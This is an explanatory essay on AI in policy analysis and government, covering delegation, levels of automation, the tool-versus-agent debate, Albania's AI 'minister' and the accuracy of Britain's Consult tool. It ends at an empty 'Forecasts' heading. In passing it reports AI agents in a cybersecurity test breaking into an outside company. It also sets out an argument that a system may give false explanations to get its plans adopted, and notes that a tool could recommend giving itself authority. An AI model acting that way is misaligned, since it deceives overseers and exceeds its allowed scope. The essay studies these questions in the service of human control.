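# Using AI for policy analysis and government while keeping institutions under human control

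## Policy analysis, public decisions and the place of AI

Public policy is what a government sets out to do about a problem that many people share, such as unsafe roads or a shortage of water. It involves both policy analysis and governance. Policy analysis means collecting, interpreting and synthesising information about the problem, and setting out options for those who decide. For example, an analyst might recommend a higher price for water. Governance means using authority to make, apply and revise decisions that bind other people, as a council does when it sets that price.

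Artificial intelligence is now used in both policy analysis and public decisions, mostly in the form of language models, which are programs that generate text. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) finds it in American agencies, courts and legislative offices, and concludes that people are already governed with AI, though not by it. Some writers would let AI systems settle public questions themselves. Whether a government is using AI or handing decisions to it depends a good deal on the stage of policymaking at which the system's output is used, and on what people then do with that output.

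### One policy from start to finish

Textbooks usually divide policymaking into stages. RUFORUM's *Policy content, types, cycles and analysis*, teaching material from a network of African universities, lists five standard stages: agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. It also lists the eight steps in Peter Bridgman and Glyn Davis's *Australian Policy Handbook*, where the decision comes sixth, after much of the work that shapes it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Assessing the Stages Model* reports the criticism that this approach has fragmented research, because scholars tend to study one stage and neglect the rest.

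Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymaking as information processing by institutions that have more information than they can attend to. They name four functions, which are collecting information, interpreting it, synthesizing it and drafting policies. They assume without argument that no part of this processing is neutral, but a hypothetical water reform gives good reason to accept the assumption.

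In a hypothetical city, the reservoir has fallen three summers in a row, and every household pays the same flat charge however much water it uses. Someone has to notice the problem and define it. Households may be wasting water, or the mains may be leaking. A new price would do little about leaks, so a council that asks its staff "how should we price water?" has already assumed that household waste is the cause.

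The staff next gather meter readings, bills, rainfall data, the experience of other cities and letters from residents. These records are incomplete. In a block with one shared meter, each tenant's use goes unrecorded, and the people who write to a council are seldom a fair sample of the people who will pay. When staff decide how long to keep looking for the people missing from the records, they are partly judging how much those people matter.

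In interpretation, an analyst turns the records into claims about causes and effects. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPS-Bench*, a test of AI systems on policy analysis, that this requires working out whom a measure affects, how they will respond and what follows from that. Their running example is the American export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips, which affected foundries, foreign toolmakers and governments not named in the rule. A water price also affects unnamed parties, such as tenants whose landlord pays the bill and then raises the rent.

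Who looks wasteful can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose staff are studying a tariff of $1 per cubic metre for the first ten cubic metres a month and $3 for each one after that. A couple using 9 cubic metres pays $9, while a family of six using 21 pays $43, about twice as much per cubic metre. The family uses more per household, but the couple uses more per person, at 4.5 cubic metres each against 3.5. More metering will not settle which measure is fair.

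Then the staff synthesise what they have into options, such as this tariff, the same tariff with a rebate for large families, and a ban on watering gardens. Imagine that under the plain tariff nine households in ten would pay $2 a month less than they do now, and the tenth would pay $18 more. "The average bill does not change" and "one household in ten will pay $216 more a year" are both true summaries, but a councillor with time for only one sentence could easily vote differently depending on which one she read.

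Drafting is less clerical than it looks. It is the part of policy analysis closest to the decision, because the draft's wording becomes the rule if the council adopts it. For example, a summary may describe an automatic rebate and a rebate "on application" in the same way, but a family that never hears of the scheme will pay in full if it has to apply.

After the council votes, the water department sends out bills, rules on rebate claims and chases debts. A clerk who refuses a claim is making a small binding decision of his own. After a year or so, somebody reviews the results. The University of Auckland's *What is Public Policy?* suggests asking at this stage how to measure success and who should help measure it, and notes that the answers may lead back to a new agenda, a new decision or a change in how officials apply the old one. If water use fell during an unusually wet summer, the drop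 may be due entirely to the weather rather than the tariff.

### What makes a decision binding

The vote changes the standing of the text. In discussing political authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes directives that give people reasons to act from expert statements that give them reasons to believe. A hydrologist's forecast gives a resident reason to believe that the reservoir will run low, while the tariff gives her a reason to pay, even if she thinks it a mistake.

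Whether the council may demand this of her depends on its legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes legitimacy as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them. It is an institution's right to make binding decisions, which is separate from how good those decisions are. An engineering firm that designed a far better tariff than the council's would still have no right to bill anyone.

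The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, calls institutions the rules of the game in a society. In his Nobel lecture, he includes formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as customs, and the means of enforcing both. For the city, examples would be the statute that lets the council charge for water, a custom of not cutting homes off in winter, and the courts that collect debts. In everyday use, "institutions" also means the bodies that work under these rules, such as councils, courts and ministries.

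A council cannot settle every rebate claim itself, so it delegates. Delegation means giving another party the power to settle a question, so that its answer stands unless someone intervenes. Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that carries out the task the agent. They study what goes wrong when the two have different information or different goals. Schneier and Sanders use "principal" in this sense when they call elected representatives the principals of legislative staff. In the city, residents delegate to the council, the council delegates to the water department, and the department may delegate to a billing company. The department knows the pipes better than the councillors do, and it may care more about steady revenue than about large families. Councils use audits and reports to keep these differences in check.

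They also rely on feedback loops, in which people observe the results of a decision, judge them and use them to correct it. Unpaid bills, many complaints, a lawsuit or a lost election can start one. The loop fails if nobody collects the results or if nobody has the power to change the tariff.

### Language models and agents

A language model continues text. Developers first train it to predict missing or next words in a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. They then train it further on smaller collections for particular tasks, and adjust it to fit human preferences and safety requirements. Fourie and colleagues explain that, when someone uses the model, the program splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into numbers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It picks partly at random,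 so the same question can produce different answers. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of an exact number. An AI agent is a language model inside another program that runs it many times to carry out a task. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes one such program, a "scaffold", which guides the model through a long piece of research with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents for parts of the work. If the tools include a billing system or an email account, the agent can change a record or send a letter as well as produce text for someone to read.

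Software engineers and economists mean different things by "agent". An AI agent that drafts a memo for the water department becomes the department's agent in the economists' sense only when its answer to some question stands unless someone intervenes. A much simpler program could also be an agent in that sense if staff let its answers stand.

A model could help the city's staff with all four functions. Fourie and colleagues expect language models to search more text than a team could read, compare large amounts of material and combine it into a first overview for experts to question. They rate the models highest at drafting, but caution that whatever is missing from a model's training text will be largely missing from its output. A summary of ten thousand residents' letters would also leave out the views of tenants who never wrote.

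### What the strongest systems of late 2026 can do

The leading models can now do a good part of an analyst's desk work. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name, released in September, accepts up to a million tokens in a single request, enough for thousands of pages of evidence. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test close to policy work, in which a model answers questions using real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate how much California's Medicaid programme, a form of public health insurance, spent on medical transport. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That is impressive, but it got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and a user who asks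 only once does not know whether the answer is correct.

AI forecasting has improved faster than most people in the field expected. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and programs, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Governments have started to buy AI forecasting services. The forecasting firm Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

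A council, though, mostly needs to answer a harder kind of question, such as how much less water the city will use if it adopts the tariff than if it does not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts thought that the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. Even a good conditional forecast might mislead the council, because cities may be more likely to raise prices in a drought, when residents are already saving water. A forecast of low use "if the tariff passes" could then reflect the drought more than the tariff. One remedy is to have the system make forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy.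 At least one company tries something like this, but the essay identifies no study of how well it works. The institute is exploring the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Other researchers have language models play the affected parties and watch how they react. The results can look convincing and still be wrong. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 such studies, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone to validate their results. Scores for a model working by itself are also not enough for a water department to decide whether to adopt it. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends comparing people who work with the system against the institution's existing process, which seems the right test for a city as well.

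### Three questions about control

Suppose the water department buys such a system. In the first year it summarises letters. Later it ranks rebate claims and a clerk confirms the ranking. Eventually nobody opens the claims at the bottom of the list. The council never voted to let software refuse rebates, but the ranking now stands unless someone intervenes. At what point does help with analysis become delegation, and how does an institution notice that this has happened?

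The supplier might then double its price. The department is dependent on the system if it can no longer stop using it at an acceptable cost or within an acceptable time, perhaps because the staff who could forecast demand without it have left. Fourie and colleagues list both deskilling and dependency among the risks of language models. The first of their five principles for using these models is control, which includes remaining able to do the work without them. Every office relies on tools it would not want to lose, so what separates dependence from ordinary reliance, and how does dependence come about?

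Schneier and Sanders expect governments to use AI more, but they do not expect AI to govern anyone fully any time soon. The city in the example corrects its mistakes because residents complain, sue, vote and sometimes refuse to pay, and because officials understand enough of the work to respond. The longer-run question is whether institutions that people run, and that feedback corrects, can last once AI systems do most of that work better than the officials can.

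## When an AI tool becomes a delegate

The system the water department bought to summarise letters looked like a narrow tool, meaning an AI system that is confined to a stated task and whose output has no effect until a person uses it. A system can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other.

Suppose a welfare office runs a program that compares the income a claimant has reported with the income on her tax record, and cuts her payment if the second figure is higher. The task is narrow, but the cut stands until she notices it and appeals, so the program has more authority than most of the people who work in the office. The same office might ask a chatbot to comment on a draft budget and then ignore the comments, in which case the chatbot has no authority even though it can discuss almost anything.

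In practice, an AI system's generality and authority often increase together, which may be why people treat them as the same thing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI systems become more autonomous as they become more general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) holds that even a very capable system need not pursue goals on its own, but expects that economic and practical pressure to reduce human review will push developers toward systems that do. Still, an office that buys a more general model does not have to act on its answers without review, and should make that decision separately. A narrow assignment also does not by itself keep a system within its limits. The evaluation group METR reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

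### Levels of automation

Engineers had to describe degrees of machine authority long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the usual scales to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, combine levels of this kind with four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Applied to a rebate claim, the ten levels look roughly like this.

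| Level | What the computer does with the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the clerk reads the claim and rules on it |
| 2 | Lists every ruling the clerk could make |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one ruling |
| 5 | Issues the recommended ruling if the clerk approves |
| 6 | Issues it after a set time unless the clerk vetoes it |
| 7 | Issues it, then informs the clerk |
| 8 | Issues it, and informs the clerk only if she asks |
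| 9 | Issues it, and informs the clerk only if the program selects the case for her attention |
| 10 | Issues it and takes no account of the clerk |

Formal delegation begins at level 6. At level 5, claims pile up when the clerk goes on holiday, whereas at level 6 the computer settles them while she is away. The change may take a programmer one line of code, but it means a family no longer needs the clerk to act before it can get its money.

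The scheme is most useful for policy work because it lets a single system sit at different levels for different functions. In acquiring information, a search program that finds studies of water prices and leaves staff to sort them has a low level of automation. A filter that discards residents' letters as duplicates without telling anyone has a high one. In analysis, a demand forecast that shows its assumptions leaves staff more to do than a single figure that goes straight into the budget. In choosing an action, a system that recommends one tariff is more automated than one that drafts four. Drafting falls between choosing an action and carrying it out, since an adopted draft becomes the rule. Sending out monthly bills is part of carrying out the action. A city can automate billing almost completely and give up little important control, because the council has already set the price and residents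 can dispute their bills.

So council members could cast every vote themselves while relying on software that had discarded the letters most likely to change their minds. A rating of the final choice alone would not show this. The scale also assumes that the clerk at level 5 really decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a newer scheme with five levels, each named after the role left to the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. At the fourth level, where the user is an approver, the paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

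### Five tests for a delegate

A department can place its own systems more reliably by asking five questions about each.

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that officials who review a system's outputs often come too late, because someone has already decided what the system should optimise, which data it uses and which trade-offs it may make. He calls the belief that such review preserves accountability the "oversight fallacy". In his hypothetical city, a management system sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra officers then record more incidents, which seem to confirm the system's predictions. A reviewer looking for malfunctions finds none, because every step follows the stated objectives.

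A councillor choosing among three tariffs written by an AI system has a real but limited choice. She has more control if she can add a fourth and has staff who could work out what it would cost. If nobody has proposed an option of their own for a year, the system is setting the range of policies the council considers.

Some of the cases that Santoro groups together differ in what happens if nobody acts. Los Angeles and New York use systems that adjust traffic signals continuously, and the lights change whether or not an official is watching. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model produces risk scores to support child welfare screening, but a screener still makes the decision. Santoro treats both as a form of delegated authority, which seems premature for the second. Little of this difference would remain, however, if the screener always followed the score.

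A right of appeal does little for a claimant who wins six months after her eviction, so reversal has to come soon enough to help. It also requires an official with the power to order it and records that show what the correct result would have been.

Someone should have to explain an AI tool's decision and face consequences if the explanation is poor. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as badly chosen data, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh equity against efficiency. A software supplier can answer for some administrative errors. Elected officials are responsible for the political ones, but they may find that a contractor already decided how to weigh such goals when configuring the software.

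The question about inaction identifies formal delegation, and the other four help find delegation that the organisation chart doesn't show. They shouldn't be added up into a score, because automatic billing runs without anyone acting and may be acceptable, while a system that waits for approval can still steer a policy if it supplies both the question and all the answers.

### Tool AI and agent AI

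Writers on AI safety have argued since at least 2012 about whether advanced systems would remain tools. That year Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute was a research charity that studied the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, and he complained that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

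Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then displays that action and the reasoning behind it, whereas an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could build even a vastly intelligent system as a tool. He thought this would be safer, because deception would serve no purpose in a program that only reports its calculation. He also expected that programmers would normally build such systems this way, because most software already worked like that.

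Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute challenged several of these premises in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that most software does not make suggestions; a car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver. He also thought that displaying the reasoning would be much harder than it sounded. A chess computer may choose a pawn move by searching billions of positions, and after a dozen such answers the user is accepting them without understanding them. If developers require understandable explanations but score the system on how well things turn out, it may produce a false explanation because that explanation gets a good plan adopted. This is perhaps his most serious objection for a government, since officials see the explanation but rarely the calculation behind it.

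The writer Gwern raised the economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues mostly that buyers would rather have a task done for them than get excellent advice on how to do it. Human checking also accounts for a growing share of the delay as machines get faster. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast.

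The same arithmetic applies in the rebate office. Suppose a clerk spends twenty minutes writing up each claim and ten minutes checking it. Software that writes up claims instantly lets her finish three times as many. After that, any more time saved has to come from checking, and a manager with a backlog can see this as easily as a trader can.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to think will outperform one that can't. He adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always act like one by only reporting, though he admits this assumes the agent can learn when to stop acting. Even if he is right, the conclusion matters less for public decisions than it first appears. An AI system that directs its own research may well be the better analyst, but a council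 can let it choose what to read without giving it the authority to decide any rebate claim.

His economic argument applies better here, though in a weaker form. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop loses money to rivals that don't, whereas a city doesn't lose its water customers to a rival city. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but says the pressure for it never goes away. In government that pressure comes from backlogs and budgets, and it can also come from the tool's own recommendations. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a system asked for the best plan within its owner's resources may find that the most effective resource is the system itself. If a department asked how to clear its claims cheaply, the tool could well recommend letting the software decide them.

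Karnofsky was right that the second step is separable, since developers can give a language model tools or withhold them. But buyers have kept adding that step, much as Gwern expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a change from instructions such as "send this email" to goals such as "increase customer satisfaction". A water department would make the same change if it stopped asking the system for a list of late payers and asked it to reduce arrears.

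Some researchers want to keep the steps apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but is not built to pursue goals and has few means of acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) extends the idea by putting any agency in audited code around the predictor, or in human procedures, so that people can inspect the goals instead of guessing what the model has learned. This is attractive for public administration, where the rule for refusing a claim should be written down anyway. But it governs only the software's behavior, and Karnofsky's tool would still become a delegate if everyone who used it did what it recommended. Gwern makes this point about Google Maps itself, whose directions change a city's traffic because so many drivers follow them.

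### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Its title was minister of state for digital intelligence, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. The state's information agency first built it as a chatbot using Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, and citizens knew it as an assistant for obtaining documents on the government's website.

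Despite the title of minister, Diella was legally a project of the prime minister's. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to sit in parliament, which rules out a chatbot. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

Rama promised more than this, saying the system would manage and award all public tenders and free them entirely from corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, which adds that the government gave no details of human oversight or of protection against manipulation. Taken literally, this would have delegated the decision on every public contract to a program. It is unclear whether Diella has ever awarded one by itself. By September 2026, Rama was describing a tool when he told the UN General Assembly about an AI "instrument" for more accessible services and a more accountable state,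 as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

In a New York Times interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals. He also called Albania a country of cousins, where impartial dealings are hard to achieve. A program has no personal ties, but the people who write the tender criteria, choose the data and maintain the servers do. A year after the appointment, the agency that had built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, had already called the minister a smokescreen for the diversion of funds. Even if these allegations prove unfounded, the case shows that once a program evaluates bids,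 a corrupt official would try to influence the people who build and run it.

A lawsuit made it fairly clear who was responsible. The actress Anila Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant under a contract that expired at the end of 2025, and she objected to becoming the face of a minister. Newsit lists the defendants as the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency. Bisha did not sue the chatbot itself, since it has no money and holds no office. Early in 2026, Ta Nea reports, an administrative court in Tirana declined to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's €1 million claim to go forward.

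### The Emirati plan for lawmaking

The United Arab Emirates has a less showy plan that could matter more. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expected it to cut the time it takes to make a law by up to 70%. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would also become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

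Formally, this is all advice. Ministers still approve bills, an advisory council debates them and the country's rulers ratify them, so a suggestion that everyone ignores has no effect. But a system that monitors every law and reports which ones need amending does much to set the agenda, and it also writes the first option. If it then measures how well its own amendment worked, ministers will need other evidence to find out whether it was wrong.

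The effect of the promised speed depends on which steps get shorter. Few people would miss the slow work of searching old statutes for contradictions, but shortening consultation and debate could leave people less chance to object. The same concern arises over American agencies' use of AI to draft regulations. The Emirates have fewer outside checks than most countries that might copy the plan, since most residents are foreigners without a vote.

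### An adviser nobody refuses

A hypothetical council has discussed, voted on and adopted all 400 recommendations its AI system has made in three years. The system is at level 4 because nothing takes effect without a vote, but is it still a tool?

A council that adopts all 400 of an AI tool's recommendations may be checking each one carefully and receiving very good advice. An independent review of similar advice can help test this. Suppose the review finds that one recommendation in fifty contains a mistake that a competent official would catch. At that rate, about eight of the 400 would be expected to contain one. If mistakes occur independently, the chance that none do is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 3 in 10,000, so the council has almost certainly adopted advice it should have refused. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other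 evidence should lead one to reject it. Gwern expects users to check less as they come to trust a system, so a good record may itself weaken the review.

The same thing can happen with no official involved. Lenz and Gramatikov's *When Robots Start Running the Show* discusses apps that would compare candidates with a citizen's values and tell her how to vote. Any one voter could ignore the advice, but if most followed it without much thought, the people who designed the questionnaire would have a large say in choosing the government.

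Whether the council's adviser is a tool therefore depends on whether the councillors would refuse bad advice. If they would not, it is a delegate in practice, even if the law treats it as a tool. Britain has long had a similar arrangement. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but the last monarch to withhold it was Queen Anne, in 1708. Ministers still give the King "advice", but everyone understands that the ministers govern. But ministers are accountable to Parliament and the voters. An AI system whose advice the council always took would have similar power without that accountability, and the councillors would have to answer for decisions they could not explain.

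## What AI tools for policy analysis do and how reliable they are

To refuse bad advice from an AI tool, officials need some idea of how often the tool is wrong. Some of the most detailed published measurements of this are for software that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. British departments run about 600 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or hired consultants usually read the responses, sort them by theme and count how often each theme comes up, which can take months.

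Consult is an AI tool that does most of this sorting. The Incubator for AI, a team in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it as part of Humphrey, a suite of tools for civil servants. The suite also included Redbox, which summarised documents and drafted briefing notes for 5,330 officials at its peak. The government stopped developing Redbox after companies such as Microsoft began offering similar products.

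### How Consult sorts responses

DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, describes the tool as a series of prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The program first adds background on the proposal to the consultation question. The model then labels each answer by whether it agrees or disagrees, and lists the topics in each batch of answers. It merges these lists and rewords the topics in neutral terms. Finally, it assigns each answer all the topics that apply, if any, and gives a reason.

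A tenant might write, "I'd support the new water price if my landlord couldn't pass it on, but he will." Her answer is hard to label as agreement or disagreement. A topic such as "effects on tenants" would preserve her point, but only if it is on the final list of topics.

People check the process at two points. Before the model assigns themes to answers, policy staff review the list and can merge, split, add or rename themes. Reviewers later see individual answers next to their assigned themes and correct mistakes with tick boxes. In a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, for example, staff split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one theme for each, which suited the decisions they had to make. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff found reviewing the list slow and demanding, and that each round was as hard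 as the last.

The tool's best-known use was in a 2025 official review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking time comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. At 23 seconds an answer, the median in the Scottish consultation, they could check about 3,400 answers in 22 hours. The UK government had already announced in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

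Consult was useful in the review, but its part was smaller than the figure of 50,000 responses suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage. Two of these campaigns used formats that the commission could not merge into its main analysis. The commission's policy experts also read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually.

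### How accurate it is

The Incubator for AI ran the published evaluations of its own tool, Consult. These evaluations mostly use the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned themes that were right) and recall (the share of right themes that the tool found). Suppose a reviewer sees two themes in an answer and Consult assigns only one of them. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67. The evaluators average this score over all the answers except those with no themes.

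The largest evaluation is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), done for the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability and health benefits. 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to individual questions, and 17,000 of those answers each had two reviewers.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier evaluation |
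| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability and health benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Consult's scores show that it is good at this task, but they are weaker evidence for the government's conclusion, drawn from the water results, that it was at least as accurate as people. In the Scottish and benefits evaluations, reviewers saw the themes Consult had assigned and changed them if they disagreed, rather than sorting the answers from scratch. A reviewer who accepted every theme without reading the answers would therefore have given Consult a perfect score.

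When reviewers start from the tool's answer, their labels also tend to agree more with the tool's than with each other's. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Consult scores 0.8 against each reviewer, while the reviewers score 0.67 against each other, even though both thought Consult had missed something. In an early test described by DSIT, two policy advisers labelled the answers themselves and a senior colleague supplied the correct labels. Consult matched 62% of her labels, and the advisers matched 70–73%. The test covered only 200 answers to each of three questions and gave no credit for partial matches.

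The benefits evaluation gives another reason for caution, because Consult's score seems to depend heavily on who does the reviewing or on the list of themes. When two people reviewed the same sample of campaign responses, Consult scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, Consult's score jumped to 0.86, which the Incubator for AI found encouraging.

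Some of the results are more reassuring. Reviewers changed the themes at almost the same rate for people who reported a disability as for those who did not. In the benefits consultation, their corrections moved common themes by an average of only half a place in the frequency ranking. The rankings were less stable in Scotland. On one question, Consult assigned theme A to 318 answers and theme B to 277, but after corrections B led by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three themes as unchanged. The same three themes did stay on top, but their order changed, so a minister who read only the most common theme would see a different one after the corrections.

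Most of Consult's errors are omissions. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times. In Scotland, Consult labelled only 47 answers as raising something "other" than the listed themes, while reviewers used that label 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes, and staff later thought most of the missing themes had been on the tool's longer original list. Consult may therefore be better at finding themes than its results suggest, because some are lost when the list is shortened.

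### A theme that goes missing

Suppose 50,000 people respond to a national consultation on water prices. A thousand of them object that a new tariff would penalise people who use dialysis machines at home, which need a lot of water. An AI tool misses this theme in 200 of their responses. Officials then check 500 responses chosen at random.

The error affects 200 of the 50,000 responses, or 0.4%, so the officials should expect to find two in a random check of 500. They have about a 13% chance (0.996 to the power of 500) of finding none. Even if they find two, the tool will appear 99.6% accurate on this theme, although it left out a fifth of the people who raised it. A random check is much better at catching a theme that is missing altogether, since about ten of the 500 responses would mention it.

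The theme comes from only 2% of respondents. The benefits evaluation excluded themes below 5% from its comparison of rankings, on the grounds that they have less effect on overall interpretation. That is reasonable for describing general opinion, but the importance of a point raised in a consultation doesn't depend only on how many people raise it. A single response can reveal a flaw that the people who wrote the policy had not considered.

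A larger check of about 1,150 responses would reduce the chance of seeing none of the errors to 1%, and at 23 seconds each it would take a little over seven hours. Officials could also look more closely at responses labelled as giving no reason, where omissions are most likely. When reviewers in Scotland added the "other" label, about a third of the time they were replacing that one.

AI summaries can also represent minority opinions less well than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found this in every language model it tested when the models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. *When Models Disagree* (2026) suggests looking at where different models and prompts give different results, instead of relying on one accuracy score. Officials could first read the responses on which results differ, though this would miss any error that all the models share.

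Even a perfect count would describe only the people who responded. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) recommends treating themes drawn from large collections of text as qualitative insights rather than as estimates of what the population thinks.

### Tools in parliaments

Parliaments mostly use AI for work on bills and amendments. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several examples. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. A project backed by Italy's lower house summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies classifies legislative material with a program called Ulysses, which now includes a chatbot for staff. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for writing first drafts of the notes that explain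 each clause of a bill.

In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in a law. The mistake had let online casinos avoid about €2 million in tax a month, and the prime minister then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. The case shows that such a tool can find an expensive error that officials had missed, but it doesn't show how many errors the tool overlooked or how many false alarms it raised. Stokel-Walker gives no accuracy figures for the other parliamentary tools either. Mistakes in their summaries should be easy to catch, since a clerk can compare a summary with the amendment itself, but a wrongly grouped amendment is riskier if nobody reads it separately afterwards.

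### Simulated policies

Researchers also use language models to compare policies before anyone adopts them. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against these harms, such as teaching digital literacy better in schools. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in 2^31 ways, or just over two billion.

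The method starts with short stories, set about five years in the future, in which the harm occurs. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of measures were in force. A model aligned with ratings from members of the public then scores both versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The researchers give severity a weight of 0.65 and the number of people 0.35. If the score for severity falls from 4 to 3 and the score for people affected from 4 to 3.5, the improvement is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825.

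The overall score for a set of measures is

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the improvement averaged over the stories, C is the cost as judged by the research team, and D is the public's support for the measures. An analyst chooses the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm then searches for good sets by keeping high-scoring combinations, mixing them and making small random changes. With equal weights it selects a few cheap and popular measures, whereas a heavier weight on reducing harm produces a longer and more varied list. The choice of weights is therefore a political judgement, and it helps that the formula makes this visible.

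M measures only how much less harmful a story seems, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the model's scores match people's ratings of the stories, that doesn't show that a policy would work. For example, the model might rewrite a story about a struggling family so that a water rebate arrives and they can pay their bill, but a real family may never hear that they have to apply. Barnett and colleagues propose using the method to decide which policies deserve a proper evaluation. That seems sensible, as long as officials don't discard an option merely because its story scored poorly.

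### Forecasts

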